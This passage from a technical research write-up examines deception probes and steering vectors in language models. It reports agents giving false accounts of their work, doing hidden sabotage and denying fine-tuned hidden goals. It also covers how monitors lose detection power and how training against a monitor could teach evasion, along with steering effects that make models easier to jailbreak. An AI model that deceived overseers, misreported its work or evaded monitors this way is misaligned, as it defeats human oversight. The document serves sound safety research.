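Pr(deceptive | hedging) = [Pr(guess "deceptive" | hedging) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1)

If ε₀ = 0.9 and ε₁ = 0.7, and the predictor guesses "deceptive" on 34% of the texts that hedge, the true share of deceptive texts among them is (0.34 − 0.1)/0.6 = 40%. If it guesses "deceptive" on 13% of the texts that don't hedge, the true share among those is 5%. Hedging is then strong evidence of deception in this traffic, even if it was not in training. The last step adds the two pieces of evidence as log-odds and subtracts the log-odds of the base rate once, because both include it.

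The method requires the stable predictor to be better than chance and the two features to be *conditionally independent given the label*. The stable score must therefore be unrelated to hedging among honest texts, and also among deceptive texts. The correction relies on this because it applies the same error rates to texts with and without hedging. The final sum relies on it because it would otherwise count shared evidence twice.

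Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in which the stable feature matched the label 75% of the time in every environment. The unstable feature matched it 95% or 70% of the time, depending on the training environment, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Ordinary training produced a classifier with 9.9% test accuracy. A stable-only version of their method reached 74.7%, and the adapted version reached 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. In a second dataset the two features were dependent given the label, which violates the method's assumption, but the method still reached 88.6%. They suggest that the violation may have been mild in the test environment, or that a weaker assumption is enough. On a medical imaging dataset, all properly tuned methods performed about equally well.

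None of this justifies keeping an unstable feature at its old weight, which caused the 9.9%. The feature is safe only after someone refits it on the new traffic.

Deception in deployment is a hard case for the method, partly because it is rare. By the definition above, even a good core score is unstable between training data that are half deceptive and traffic with one deceptive run in 10,000, unless someone corrects for the base rate. The method also needs a lot of data. Suppose the error rates are the same as above, 80% of deceptive texts and 20% of honest ones hedge, and one text in 10,000 is deceptive. The predictor's guesses then differ by only about 0.02 percentage points between texts with and without hedging, and detecting that difference at two standard errors would take about 44 million texts.

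The third reason is more serious because more data would not help. If the predictor's false-alarm rate on honest texts that hedge were 10.1% rather than 10.0%, the correction would attribute the extra 0.1 percentage points to deception. It would then estimate that about 0.17% of texts that hedge are deceptive, four times the true share. Conditional independence would therefore have to hold almost exactly, but it is likely to fail whenever something else, such as a request for fiction, changes both the tone of an honest text and the probe's score.

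### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence on how much correlates shift in practice between a deception probe's training data and the settings where it would be used. They trained 2,000 probes on instruction pairs like the running example, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They varied the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer, and the rule for choosing tokens. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the layer explained only 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the token rule 0.6%. On a model with 70 billion parameters, the prompts explained 71.0%.

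They conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. But the toy model of the mean difference predicts much the same result, because both sides of each pair contain the same facts and differ only in their prompts. The facts can therefore contribute little to the direction, and a probe that followed only the wording of the prompts would show this pattern too. The 70.6% also depends on how different the prompts were from one another.

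For the main comparison they used ten datasets of replies that the model had written itself:

- The baseline probe, with the standard "honest person" and "deceptive person" prompts, had a mean AUROC of 0.689.
- The best single probe, which they picked on 150 held-out examples, had 0.721.
- Probes matched to the type of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure, had 0.797.

The last figure relies on hindsight, because they ran all the matched probes on each dataset and reported the best one, which an operator can't do without labelled deployment data. Two of their checks suggest that the gain isn't entirely due to luck. The probe that did best on half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, against 6.25% by chance. On synthetic data with a known type of deception, the matched probe beat the baseline in 12 of 16 cases. It was among the top three probes in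 only 8, so the type of deception is only a rough guide to which probe will do best.

Even 0.797 is too low for a monitor. If the scores of both classes were bell-shaped with equal spread, a probe at that level would catch about 12% of deceptive replies at a 1% false alarm rate. By contrast, probes trained on one part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. These probes could use every correlate in their dataset, including accidents of how its builders made it, so 0.993 doesn't predict performance in deployment. But the gap does show how much a probe's performance can depend on whether the correlates it learned still hold in the data it is tested on.

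### Why fiction and role-play need controls

The baseline probe of Natarajan and colleagues flagged many harmless examples in which the model was writing fiction. As in the outage row of the table, honest traffic had a feature that the training data tied to deception. The model has to play somebody unlike itself both when it follows the deceptive prompt in the instruction pairs and when a user wants dialogue for a villain.

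This matters a lot when the operator can tolerate only a low false-alarm rate. In an invented example, 5% of honest runs involve fiction and the monitor flags 30% of those. Fiction alone then causes false alarms on 1.5% of honest runs, which exceeds a 1% limit. The operator has to raise the threshold for all runs, so the monitor catches less misbehaviour in runs that have nothing to do with fiction.

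Role-play can also make a probe score honest replies as more deceptive than dishonest ones. One test prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and asks whether Boeing knew of software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The baseline probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, while a probe trained on prompts about overt lies scored it as honest. On the dataset that includes such cases, the baseline's AUROC was 0.374, worse than chance. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline may react to replies that depart from the assigned role.

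The sensible control is to balance role-play rather than exclude it, by training the probe on honest and deceptive replies both in and out of character. A probe trained without role-play would learn nothing about it, and one trained to treat all role-play as honest could miss a model that misleads its user while in a role. The control may hardly matter for an agent that only edits code, since few of its users ask for stories.

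### Sabotage and false reports by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues tried to make probes work in long agent runs by training them on much more varied data. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of settings. They label a transcript by whether the model says something it believes is false, so statements that are true but misleading don't count. In most of the training cases, what the model says contradicts something earlier in the same transcript, so the label doesn't depend on which model is reading.

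Several of their controls fit the reasoning above. They balanced the labels exactly and controlled for length and number of messages. In the families where models wrote their own lies, they added text that the model had not written, so that a probe couldn't use authorship as a shortcut. Length might be a useful sign of lying in some deployment, but we can't infer much about that deployment from the link between length and lying in a collection like this one.

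They also control for context when they read the score. After each step of a run, they append a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They score the activations once with the answer "No." filled in and once with "Yes.", and subtract:

contrast = score with "No." − score with "Yes."

If a feature of the run, such as its topic, raises both scores equally, its effect cancels out. The question also turns some omissions into falsehoods, because an agent that did something extra without reporting it would be lying if it answered "No."

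The tests used SHADE-Arena, in which an agent has an ordinary task and, in half of the runs, a system prompt that also gives it a hidden harmful task. Every step from the first harmful step onwards counts as positive, and the earlier steps of the same run count as negative. These earlier steps are a useful control because the agent already has the secret instruction, so a probe that only detected the instruction would raise false alarms on them. The control is stricter when there are more of these steps. The misbehaviour is still instructed, and an agent that sabotaged its task unprompted might differ internally.

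Zhang and colleagues studied deception by agents that had not been told to lie. They created 477 variants of 257 everyday tasks involving email, shopping and payments, adding pressure such as a threatening notice or a broken file. A language model judged whether each agent's report matched the record of its actions. Among the runs with a clear verdict, the share judged deceptive ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accurate reports of failed tasks counted as honest, so a probe trained on these labels can't succeed just by detecting failure.

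The two sets of probe results use different units:

| Test | Detection at 1% false alarms | Detection at 2% | Unit of detection | Unit of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 83.3% | step | step |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 75.5% | step | step |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, Nemotron-3 Ultra | 29.1% | 41.5% | step | step |
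| Zhang and colleagues, false claims | 18.9% | 56.8% | whole run | neutral turn |
| Zhang and colleagues, all three types of deception | 17.9% | 35.9% | whole run | neutral turn |

The first three rows are for one probe design, which reads six layers and many tokens at once, so it isn't a single direction. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, an average of simple linear probes did better, with 45.6% at 1%. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the thresholds on the same data they tested on, which probably inflates all these figures slightly.

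One flagged step may be enough to stop a run, so a monitor with a detection rate of 73% per step may catch more than 73% of saboteurs. But false alarms also add up over a run. Runs by the Qwen model averaged about 31 steps. With a false alarm rate of 1% per step, 27% of honest runs of that length would contain a false alarm if alarms were independent, and as few as 1% would if the alarms all fell in the same runs.

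For Zhang and colleagues, the AUROC gives a tighter limit. Their probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979, on 37 deceptive runs and 295 others. At the 2% threshold it missed 43.2% of the deceptive runs. Every honest run that it flagged must have outscored every deceptive run that it missed, and the AUROC counts each such pair as an error. If x is the share of honest runs flagged, then

0.432 · x ≤ 1 − 0.979

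so x is at most about 4.9%. The same reasoning gives at most 2.6% at the 1% threshold. This assumes that they computed the AUROC on whole runs, as their counts suggest. With 16 turns per run, independent alarms would have given 28% and 15%, so false alarms seem to cluster heavily.

The detection rates are uncertain because they are based on only 37 deceptive runs, of which 18.9% is 7 runs and 56.8% is 21. The activations also came from GLM-4.7-Flash reading transcripts written by Gemini models, so the probe can find signs of deception in the text but has no access to what the acting model computed.

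Some lies cannot be detected from the text alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues examined models that they or other researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial, which was true of one and false of the other. A probe distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight such models, the AUROC was above 0.90 for five and only 0.63 for the worst. Measuring the models' tendency to admit the goal from their output probabilities worked about as well in the median case. So a model's internals can contain evidence of a lie even when its wording contains none, though a probe may not be the only way to obtain that evidence.

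### If every correlate eventually breaks

A sceptic could object that all of this assumes conditions stay the same. Developers replace their models every few months, and a model trained against its monitor will learn to stop showing whatever the monitor detects. The sceptic would therefore remove every correlate from the start.

Replacing the model is the easier problem because a probe is fitted to one model's activations. Its builders have to refit it for the new model anyway, and they can retest each correlate when they do. Hollinsworth and colleagues refitted their probes on nine models using the same training data. Results generally improved with model size, but one design flagged 73.0% of bad steps on the large Qwen model and only 3.2% on the small Nemotron-3 Nano. A design that worked on the last model therefore needs a new test. Detection also kept improving as training data were added,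 up to the full dataset. Similarly, probes that fail under a change of style can recover when their training data become more varied.

There is much less evidence on models optimised against a monitor. Natarajan and colleagues warn that published detection methods could inform training that makes deceptive models harder to detect, but they don't test this. Eastwood and colleagues' guarantee covers environments that differ, but not an opponent who responds to the classifier. Developers can also accidentally put training pressure on a sign that a monitor relies on. Hollinsworth and colleagues point to several incidents in which this happened to a model's written reasoning.

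Removing correlates from the monitor would be a weak defence against training that penalises alarms, because such training rewards anything that lowers the monitor's score. The model might stop misbehaving, stop showing the correlate, or misbehave in a way that changes the core activations as well. Removing the correlate blocks only the second of these, and the monitor detects less misbehaviour in the meantime. It seems better to keep the monitor's score out of training and to run a second monitor that is not used in any decision about the model.

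Ordinary drift would remain, and a rise in false alarms is easier to notice than a fall in detection. An operator can spot the rise by checking a few hundred honest runs each month. Spotting the fall requires real cases of misbehaviour, of which there may be very few, or staged cases, which may not resemble the real ones.

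## Controls for a steering vector that must change one behaviour cleanly

Steering nearly always changes more than one thing, so a developer has to decide beforehand how much other change is acceptable. If B is the behaviour to change, and C₁, C₂ and so on are behaviours to protect, the aim is to choose a vector v and a strength α that

maximise the change in B, with the change in each Cⱼ no larger than a limit εⱼ

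A fair comparison between two vectors runs each at the strength where it reaches these limits.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three kinds of behaviour to protect. The model should stay fluent and keep unrelated abilities such as arithmetic. It should also keep behaviours close to the target. For example, a model steered to refuse fewer harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones. It should keep those nearby behaviours even when the inputs change, for instance when a user adds a jailbreak. Of the twelve earlier steering papers they reviewed, two had tested nearby behaviours and none had tested them under changed inputs.

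A variable is a nuisance for a steering vector if adding it pushes a protected behaviour towards its limit.

### Why a stable correlate still causes side effects

A steering vector adds every correlate it contains, even those reliably linked to the concept. For example, if refusals are always short, a monitor can safely use brevity to detect them, but a steering vector that contains brevity also shortens replies that don't refuse anything.

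Reducing the strength doesn't solve this. In the toy model, let d = v_c + k·v_z, where v_c produces refusals, v_z produces short replies, and k is the difference in the share of short texts between the positive and negative examples. If one unit of v_c adds a percentage points to the refusal rate and one unit of v_z removes b words, steering with αd adds αa points and removes αkb words. The cost in words per point of refusal is

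kb/a

which doesn't depend on α. With a = 10, b = 40 and k = 0.6, raising the refusal rate by 30 points takes 72 words off the average reply. The developer can only get a better ratio by lowering k, which means controlling for length. Real models respond less evenly than this, but reducing α will usually reduce the intended effect too.

The same reasoning applies to style, topic and general willingness to comply. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from earlier work. Zou and colleagues found that a happiness vector could make a model comply with harmful requests, and other researchers found that strengthening a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias.

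Better data might not prevent every side effect. A happiness vector could contain a separate "say yes" component because the happy examples were more agreeable, or happiness itself might make the model more agreeable. Balancing agreeableness across the two sets of examples would remove the side effect in the first case, but not necessarily in the second. If the side effect remains, the developer has to accept it, counteract it separately, or give up on making the model happier.

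### Contrastive Covariance Steering

Balancing requires knowing which variables to balance. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* proposes a method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, that needs no labels for the nuisance variables. It treats variation that also appears in other concepts as suspect and filters it out:

1. Collect texts for the target concept t and for a pool of other concepts. Average each text's activations over its tokens.
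2. Compute the mean for each concept, then the average of these means, called the grand mean. The starting vector δ is the target's mean minus the grand mean.
3. For each concept c, compute a scatter matrix S_c. For any direction, this gives the mean squared distance of the concept's texts from the grand mean along that direction.
4. Form A = S_t − r · (average of S_c over the other concepts), where r sets how heavily to penalise their variation.
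5. Take the k leading eigenvectors of A. These are the directions along which the target's scatter most exceeds the penalised scatter of the others.
6. Project δ onto the space they span, and use the result as the steering vector.

An invented example with two axes, concept and topic, shows the effect of r. The target's mean lies 2 units from the grand mean along the concept axis and 1 unit along the topic axis, and the target has a variance of 1 around its mean in every direction. The other concepts have a mean squared distance of 1 along the concept axis and 6 along the topic axis, with no correlation between the two. If we keep one eigenvector and set r = 0, the vector doesn't change, and its topic component is 50% of its concept component. This falls to 24% at r = 1 and 4% at r = 10.

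The paper tested the filter by making topic a confound in the training data. One version of the data had a natural mix of topics, and in the other about 90% of the examples came from a single topic group. The test used ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark in which a model must work a given concept into its replies to ordinary instructions. Scores run from 0 to 2 and combine how strongly the concept appears, how fluent the reply is and whether it stays on the instruction's subject. Skewing the data lowered the unfiltered vector's score from 0.565 to 0.306, and the vector had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction. With the same skewed data, the filtered vector scored 0.543 and had a cosine similarity of 0.071 with the topic direction. Using topic labels to remove the topic direction from the unfiltered vector gave a slightly higher score of 0.583.

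This test suits the method because topic also varies among the other concepts. A nuisance that varies only with the target would be harder to remove. For example, if every sad text were short and all other texts had the same length, the filter would not penalise length.

In the main comparison, the tuned method beat six other steering methods in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. On AxBench, it scored 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.84 on Gemma-2-9B. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher, at 0.97 and 1.03. Steering beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion.

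Human raters also preferred its replies overall to those of the other steering methods, but the changes were not clean. The raters judged steered replies less fluent than unsteered ones on 33% of instructions and less relevant on 41%. Some loss of relevance is inevitable on this benchmark, where an answer about something else may have to include fishing terms. Most developers would probably count such off-topic terms as a side effect.

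### Splitting the mean difference into several vectors

One can also split a mean difference into parts and look at each, instead of filtering it with the help of other concepts. Hiramatsu and colleagues do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each input as a sum of a few vectors from a fixed set.

The researchers pair each token's activation in the positive texts with the most similar activation from the negative texts in the same batch. Subtracting within each pair gives thousands of small difference vectors. Pairing similar tokens should cancel much of what the tokens contribute and leave the difference due to context. An autoencoder then learns 16 vectors and rebuilds each difference from about four of them, with non-negative weights. To find out what each vector does, the researchers steer the model with it and have a language model describe how the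 replies changed. They then discard vectors that have no clear effect, are irrelevant or duplicate another.

The tests covered two 7–8 billion parameter models, at two layers each. One dataset contrasted medical research questions with general instructions, and the other contrasted very unsafe replies with safe ones. Each vector was used to steer on 128 instructions, and a language model named the main concept it introduced each time. The vector's consistency score was the average similarity between these names. On the medical data, the mean differences scored between 0.14 and 0.21, while the averages for the separate vectors were between 0.33 and 0.46. The separate vectors also had narrower subjects, such as cell signalling or treatment procedures.

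On the safety data, the separate vectors were more consistent than the mean difference in three of four settings. In the fourth, the mean difference scored 0.504 and the separate vectors averaged 0.438, because the mean difference happened to be almost entirely about cyberattacks. A vector can therefore be consistent without representing the intended concept. Hiramatsu and colleagues also applied the same selection to randomly chosen difference vectors and found that part of the separate vectors' advantage comes from discarding unclear ones.

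Some of the vectors they extracted from the "unsafe" direction made the model *refuse*, for example by declaring the request illegal. This might happen because the model registers that it ought to refuse when it reads an unsafe exchange. They projected one of these vectors out of the mean difference and steered with the rest on StrongREJECT, a benchmark where higher scores mean more help with harmful requests:

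| Model and layer | No steering | Mean difference | Mean difference without the refusal vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 13 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.352 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | 0.022 | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 23 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The original vector had little effect in three of the four settings, which makes sense if part of it pushed the model to refuse. Removing that part made a large difference in only one setting, so refusal was probably not the only obstacle. Someone building a monitor might well keep that part, since a model's inclination to refuse is a useful sign that an exchange is unsafe. Hiramatsu and colleagues also say that the right rule for selecting vectors depends on the application.

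### When steering moves a prompt the wrong way

A vector with a good average effect can still work badly on many individual prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each set, they built mean-difference vectors from seven types of prompt. The usual type contains the chosen answer. Others leave it out and use an instruction, five worked examples or both to encourage or discourage the behaviour.

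All seven prompt types worked on average, and none was clearly best. But vectors built from the same questions with different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, so the prompt type could change the direction a lot without making steering much better or worse. Sampling noise can't explain the low similarities, because vectors from different large samples of one prompt type had a similarity above 0.99.

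Braun and colleagues measured the effect of steering on a test question as the change in the model's preference for the answer that shows the behaviour. Steering *reduced* this preference on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across the sets. A smaller preference doesn't always change the model's answer, but the average can hide these reductions. If steering raises the preference by 3 units on two thirds of questions and lowers it by 3 on the rest, the average change is +1, the same as if it had raised the preference by 1 on every question. Limits on side effects should therefore apply to particular groups of prompts as well as to the average.

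Steering was more reliable when the differences within individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative activations separated well along the vector. A developer can check both before steering. Braun and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions and one older model, Llama 2 7B, so the one-third figure may not apply to longer replies or newer models.

For refusal, the choice of examples matters too. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) computed a mean-difference vector for each of seven datasets, using 128 refusals and 128 compliant replies from each. They scored each vector by the share of prompts on which at least one steering strength changed the model's response as intended, averaged over making it comply and making it refuse. On Tülu-3-8B, the scores ranged from 0.730 to 0.990. The best dataset came from the model's own training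 mixture, but an outside dataset scored 0.977, higher than the other two from that mixture. The score excludes garbled replies but doesn't account for other side effects.

### Harmfulness and refusal

*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) describes the standard way to find a refusal vector, which is to subtract the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones. A safety-trained model refuses nearly all the harmful instructions and answers nearly all the harmless ones, so the labels "harmful" and "refused" almost coincide, as the instruction and falsehood labels did when an obedient model wrote its own replies. The vector could therefore represent the model's judgement that a request is harmful, its refusal, or both.

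To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last of the formatting tokens that follow the instruction and mark where the reply begins.

Zhao and colleagues took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the instruction and a refusal direction from the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the earlier token, activations grouped mostly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the later token, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. On Llama 2, the two directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.1. The choice of token position can therefore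 work as a control, because the model seems to represent harmfulness before its refusal is fully determined.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama 3, the highest refusal rates were 94% with the harmfulness direction and 100% with the refusal direction, although the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect on the other two models. To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from the correct "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

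The harmfulness direction produced agreement here, so it does more than make the model decline. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker because "No" is also a word of refusal. A vector that promotes such words could keep the answer at "No" even if it had changed the model's judgement. A test in which neither answer resembles a refusal would give better evidence.

The separation between classing a request as harmful and refusing it affects what a developer should steer when a model refuses too many harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues found that the model they studied internally represented such requests as harmless even while refusing them. Steering it to represent requests as less harmful would then change a classification that was already correct, and might lead it to misclassify harmful requests. But reducing refusal for all requests could also make the model comply with harmful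 ones.

### Over-refusal with and without an explicit constraint

Goyal and Daumé tested whether an explicit constraint can prevent this. They steered four models with up to 8 billion parameters to answer harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Without the constraint, the positive examples were compliant answers to these requests and to ordinary ones, and the negative examples were refusals of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests. The constrained version added refusals of harmful requests to the positive examples.

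The table shows the change caused by steering with a mean difference, first without the constraint and then with it. The safety scores run from 0 to 1 and come from a model trained to detect harmful content.

| Model | Share of dangerous-sounding harmless requests answered | Safety on harmful requests | Safety on harmful requests with a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.09 / +0.08 | −0.03 / −0.04 | −0.28 / −0.28 |
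| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.11 / +0.10 | −0.02 / −0.02 | −0.17 / −0.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.30 / +0.32 | −0.05 / −0.08 | −0.09 / −0.15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.18 / +0.18 | +0.04 / +0.04 | −0.16 / −0.16 |

The constraint made almost no difference. With or without it, the models answered more harmless requests and still refused most plainly harmful ones, but became easier to jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B lost about half of its safety score under jailbreaks, which started at 0.55. A version of the paper also covers steering against answers that are unfaithful to a source text, and Goyal and Daumé again found that protection of nearby behaviours failed when the inputs changed.

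The toy model suggests why the constraint achieves so little with a mean difference. Without it, refusal is present in none of the positive examples and all of the negatives, so the vector is roughly −v_refusal. Suppose the constrained set has equal numbers of its three kinds of positive example. A third of the positives are then refusals and a third are harmful, which gives

d ≈ −⅔ v_refusal + ⅓ v_harm

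leaving other differences aside. The model still receives the same vector on every request, whether harmful or not. The constraint has altered the mixture, but it hasn't made the steering conditional on harm.

Goyal and Daumé also tested removing the over-refusal vector's component along a vector for justified refusal, then ablating what remains. This reduced the loss of safety under jailbreaks to 0.10 on Gemma-2-2B, but the loss was still 0.25 on Llama-3.1-8B.

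They attribute the failure to jailbreaks disguising harmful requests, since the activations for these requests were close to those for harmless ones. But they measured this at the last token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model refuses. The jailbroken and harmless requests may look alike there because the model was about to accept both. Zhao and colleagues found that with some jailbreaks, activations at the end of the instruction still indicated harm. A developer might therefore measure harmfulness at that point and steer only when it is low, though persuasive rewording sometimes lowered that measurement too.

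Several methods steer selectively. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes one that checks the activations before deciding whether to steer, and another that sets the strength using both a harmfulness and a refusal direction. A selective method still needs examples of what to leave unchanged. *Steering to Say No* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, reports that training only for refusal outside a permitted scope also pushed permitted questions towards refusal, until the researchers added a penalty for altering them.

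### When controls remove the behaviour itself

A constraint can also protect a model's other behaviours by making the vector ineffective. One of Goyal and Daumé's methods learns a vector by making the desired replies as probable as possible. On a harder set of harmless requests, the share that Llama-3.1-8B answered rose by 0.32 with the unconstrained vector but fell by 0.21 with the constrained one, so the constrained vector made the model refuse more than it had before steering. The constraint also reduced the loss of safety under jailbreaks from 0.32 to 0.19, but a developer who measured only safety would have missed that the vector no longer reduced refusals of harmless requests.

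On Qwen-2.5-7B, the constraint turned a gain of 0.36 into a loss of 0.02. It also increased the drop in accuracy on a general knowledge test from 0.03 to 0.29. This is more than overcontrol, because the learned vector caused damage as well as losing its useful effect.

Controlling for too many features can remove the behaviour itself from the contrast. This is easiest to see when a behaviour consists mostly of its outward features. A typical refusal contains an apology, a statement that the model can't help, and none of the requested content. Suppose a researcher treats all three features as nuisances and balances them, so that they are just as common in the "non-refusals". The negative examples are then refusals too, and the mean difference is almost entirely noise.

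Projecting an unwanted feature out of a steering vector can also produce a full-strength vector that has little to do with the behaviour. If a vector of length 1 has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with an unwanted style direction, projecting that direction out leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.44. Many methods then rescale this vector to length 1, which multiplies any remaining estimation error by about 2.3.

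The tests of Contrastive Covariance Steering include a rival method that may have failed in this way. It keeps directions associated with the target and discards those associated with a reference set. In 20-turn conversations, at least 98% of its replies were fluent, but only 2% expressed the target concept at the start and none did by the end. Without steering, the rate stayed at 2% throughout. We can't tell whether the method discarded part of the concept or failed for another reason, but it would have ranked among the best on fluency alone.

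Contrastive Covariance Steering could also overcontrol, because its pool of other concepts determines what it removes. If the target is anger and the pool contains many kinds of agitation, the filter may penalise agitation, which is arguably part of anger. On AxBench, the method's score peaked with 20 other concepts in the pool and declined with 50. The paper mentions noise and correlated concepts as possible reasons but doesn't separate their effects.

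After adding a control, a developer should measure the vector's effect on the intended behaviour again. If that effect weakens about as much as the side effect, the controlled variable may be one of the ways the model produces the behaviour. It may then be better to keep the variable in the vector and accept a smaller change in behaviour than to remove it.

### Who decides whether tone counts

The operator of the deployed model usually has to decide whether a change in tone is a side effect, because the operator knows what its users need and is responsible for the result.

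A charity that runs a chat service for people in distress might want its model to decline questions about dangerous doses of medicine, but a curt refusal could end the conversation with someone who needs help. The charity should therefore keep warmth and an offer of other support in the vector, as part of the intended behaviour. Its positive examples should be warm refusals that offer other support, and it should count a cold refusal as a failure even if the model withheld the dose. *ALTSTEER* similarly aims to steer a model away from flat refusals and towards constructive alternatives.

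When a company supplies one model to many businesses, steering it to decline requests for malware should not change the tone each customer sets in its system prompt. A bank may want a formal assistant and a games shop a playful one. The supplier should match tone between the refusals and compliant replies used to build the vector, then check that steered and unsteered replies to ordinary questions have a similar tone under each customer's prompt.

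The reason a model gives for refusing needs a similar decision. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared vectors for refusing from lack of knowledge with vectors for refusing on safety grounds. Both generally raised the refusal rate, but they also affected the reason the model gave. If a bank used a safety vector to stop its assistant guessing at exchange rates, the assistant could tell customers that their question is dangerous.

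An operator can choose how its assistant sounds, but that authority doesn't extend to every side effect. If a vector that makes the assistant more obliging also makes it easier to jailbreak, the harm may fall on people who never use the service. The limit on how much easier it may become to jailbreak should reflect their interests too.

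## Why the best direction for reading a concept differs from the best one for changing it

The best probe and the best steering vector for a concept usually differ, even when researchers build both from the same well-balanced dataset. A probe can become more accurate by measuring noise and subtracting it. If someone adds the same vector to the activations, the part that cancelled noise pushes them in an unwanted direction. Monitors and steering vectors may therefore need different controls for reasons beyond differences in the data used to build them and the inputs used to judge them.

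### The Fisher discriminant

The Fisher discriminant is the direction whose scores separate two classes best, relative to how widely the scores spread within each class. Let d be the mean difference. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each pair of coordinates varies together among examples of the same class. If we score activations by w·h, the class averages differ by w·d, and the variance within a class is wᵀΣw. The discriminant maximises

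J(w) = (w·d)² / (wᵀΣw)

Multiplying w by a constant doesn't change J, so we can fix wᵀΣw at 1 and maximise w·d. At the maximum, the gradients of these two expressions, 2Σw and d, must lie along the same line. So Σw is proportional to d, which gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹d

The linear discriminant has the highest possible AUROC when both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. It points in the same direction as the difference between the class means if activations vary equally in all directions, but language model activations don't.

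For an example with two coordinates, let s be a signal of deception and n the formality of a text, and let the activation be

h = (s + n, n)

Deception raises s by 1 on average. Within each class, s has a variance of 0.25, n has a variance of 1, and the two are independent. The researcher has balanced formality, so n has the same average in both classes. Then

d = (1, 0)

Σ = [[1.25, 1], [1, 1]]

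Σ⁻¹ = [[4, −4], [−4, 5]]

Σ⁻¹d = (4, −4), which points along (1, −1)

| Direction | Score | AUROC | Change in s when added | Change in n when added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 0) | s + n | 0.74 | +1 | 0 |
| Discriminant (1, −1) | s | 0.92 | +2 | −1 |

The mean difference gives a noisy score because it reads only the activation's first coordinate, which mixes deception, s, with formality. The discriminant, (1, −1), subtracts the second coordinate, which leaves only s. But adding the discriminant to the activation lowers formality as well as raising s. At half strength, it raises s by 1, as the mean difference does at full strength, but it also makes the text less formal by half a standard deviation.

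Balancing the data for formality kept it out of the mean difference, but the probe still has to measure formality. Deleting the second coordinate, which records only formality, would lower the best possible AUROC from 0.92 to 0.74. A formality component therefore helps the probe but harms the steering vector, even though both come from the same balanced data.

### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues (2014) drew a similar distinction in brain imaging, between filters and patterns, and Sadeghi and Becker apply it to language models. A filter is a set of weights that extracts a signal from many measurements. A pattern describes how the measurements change with that signal.

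The pattern that belongs to a filter w is Σₕw, where Σₕ is the covariance of all the activations, with both classes pooled. Each entry of Σₕw is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. If a share π of the examples are positive, pooling the classes adds the spread between their averages:

Σₕ = Σ + π(1 − π) d dᵀ

Inserting the discriminant w = Σ⁻¹d gives

Σₕw = [1 + π(1 − π) dᵀΣ⁻¹d] d

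The term in square brackets is a number, so the discriminant's pattern is the mean difference. In the example, with equally many examples of each class, the filter is (4, −4) and its pattern is (2, 0). The filter has a large negative weight on the second coordinate, although deception doesn't change that coordinate. A probe's weights are therefore a poor guide to what changes in the model when the concept is present.

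### Which vector should be orthogonal to the other features?

A steering vector should leave other features alone, but this does not require it to be orthogonal to their vectors. That requirement applies to the direction used to read the concept.

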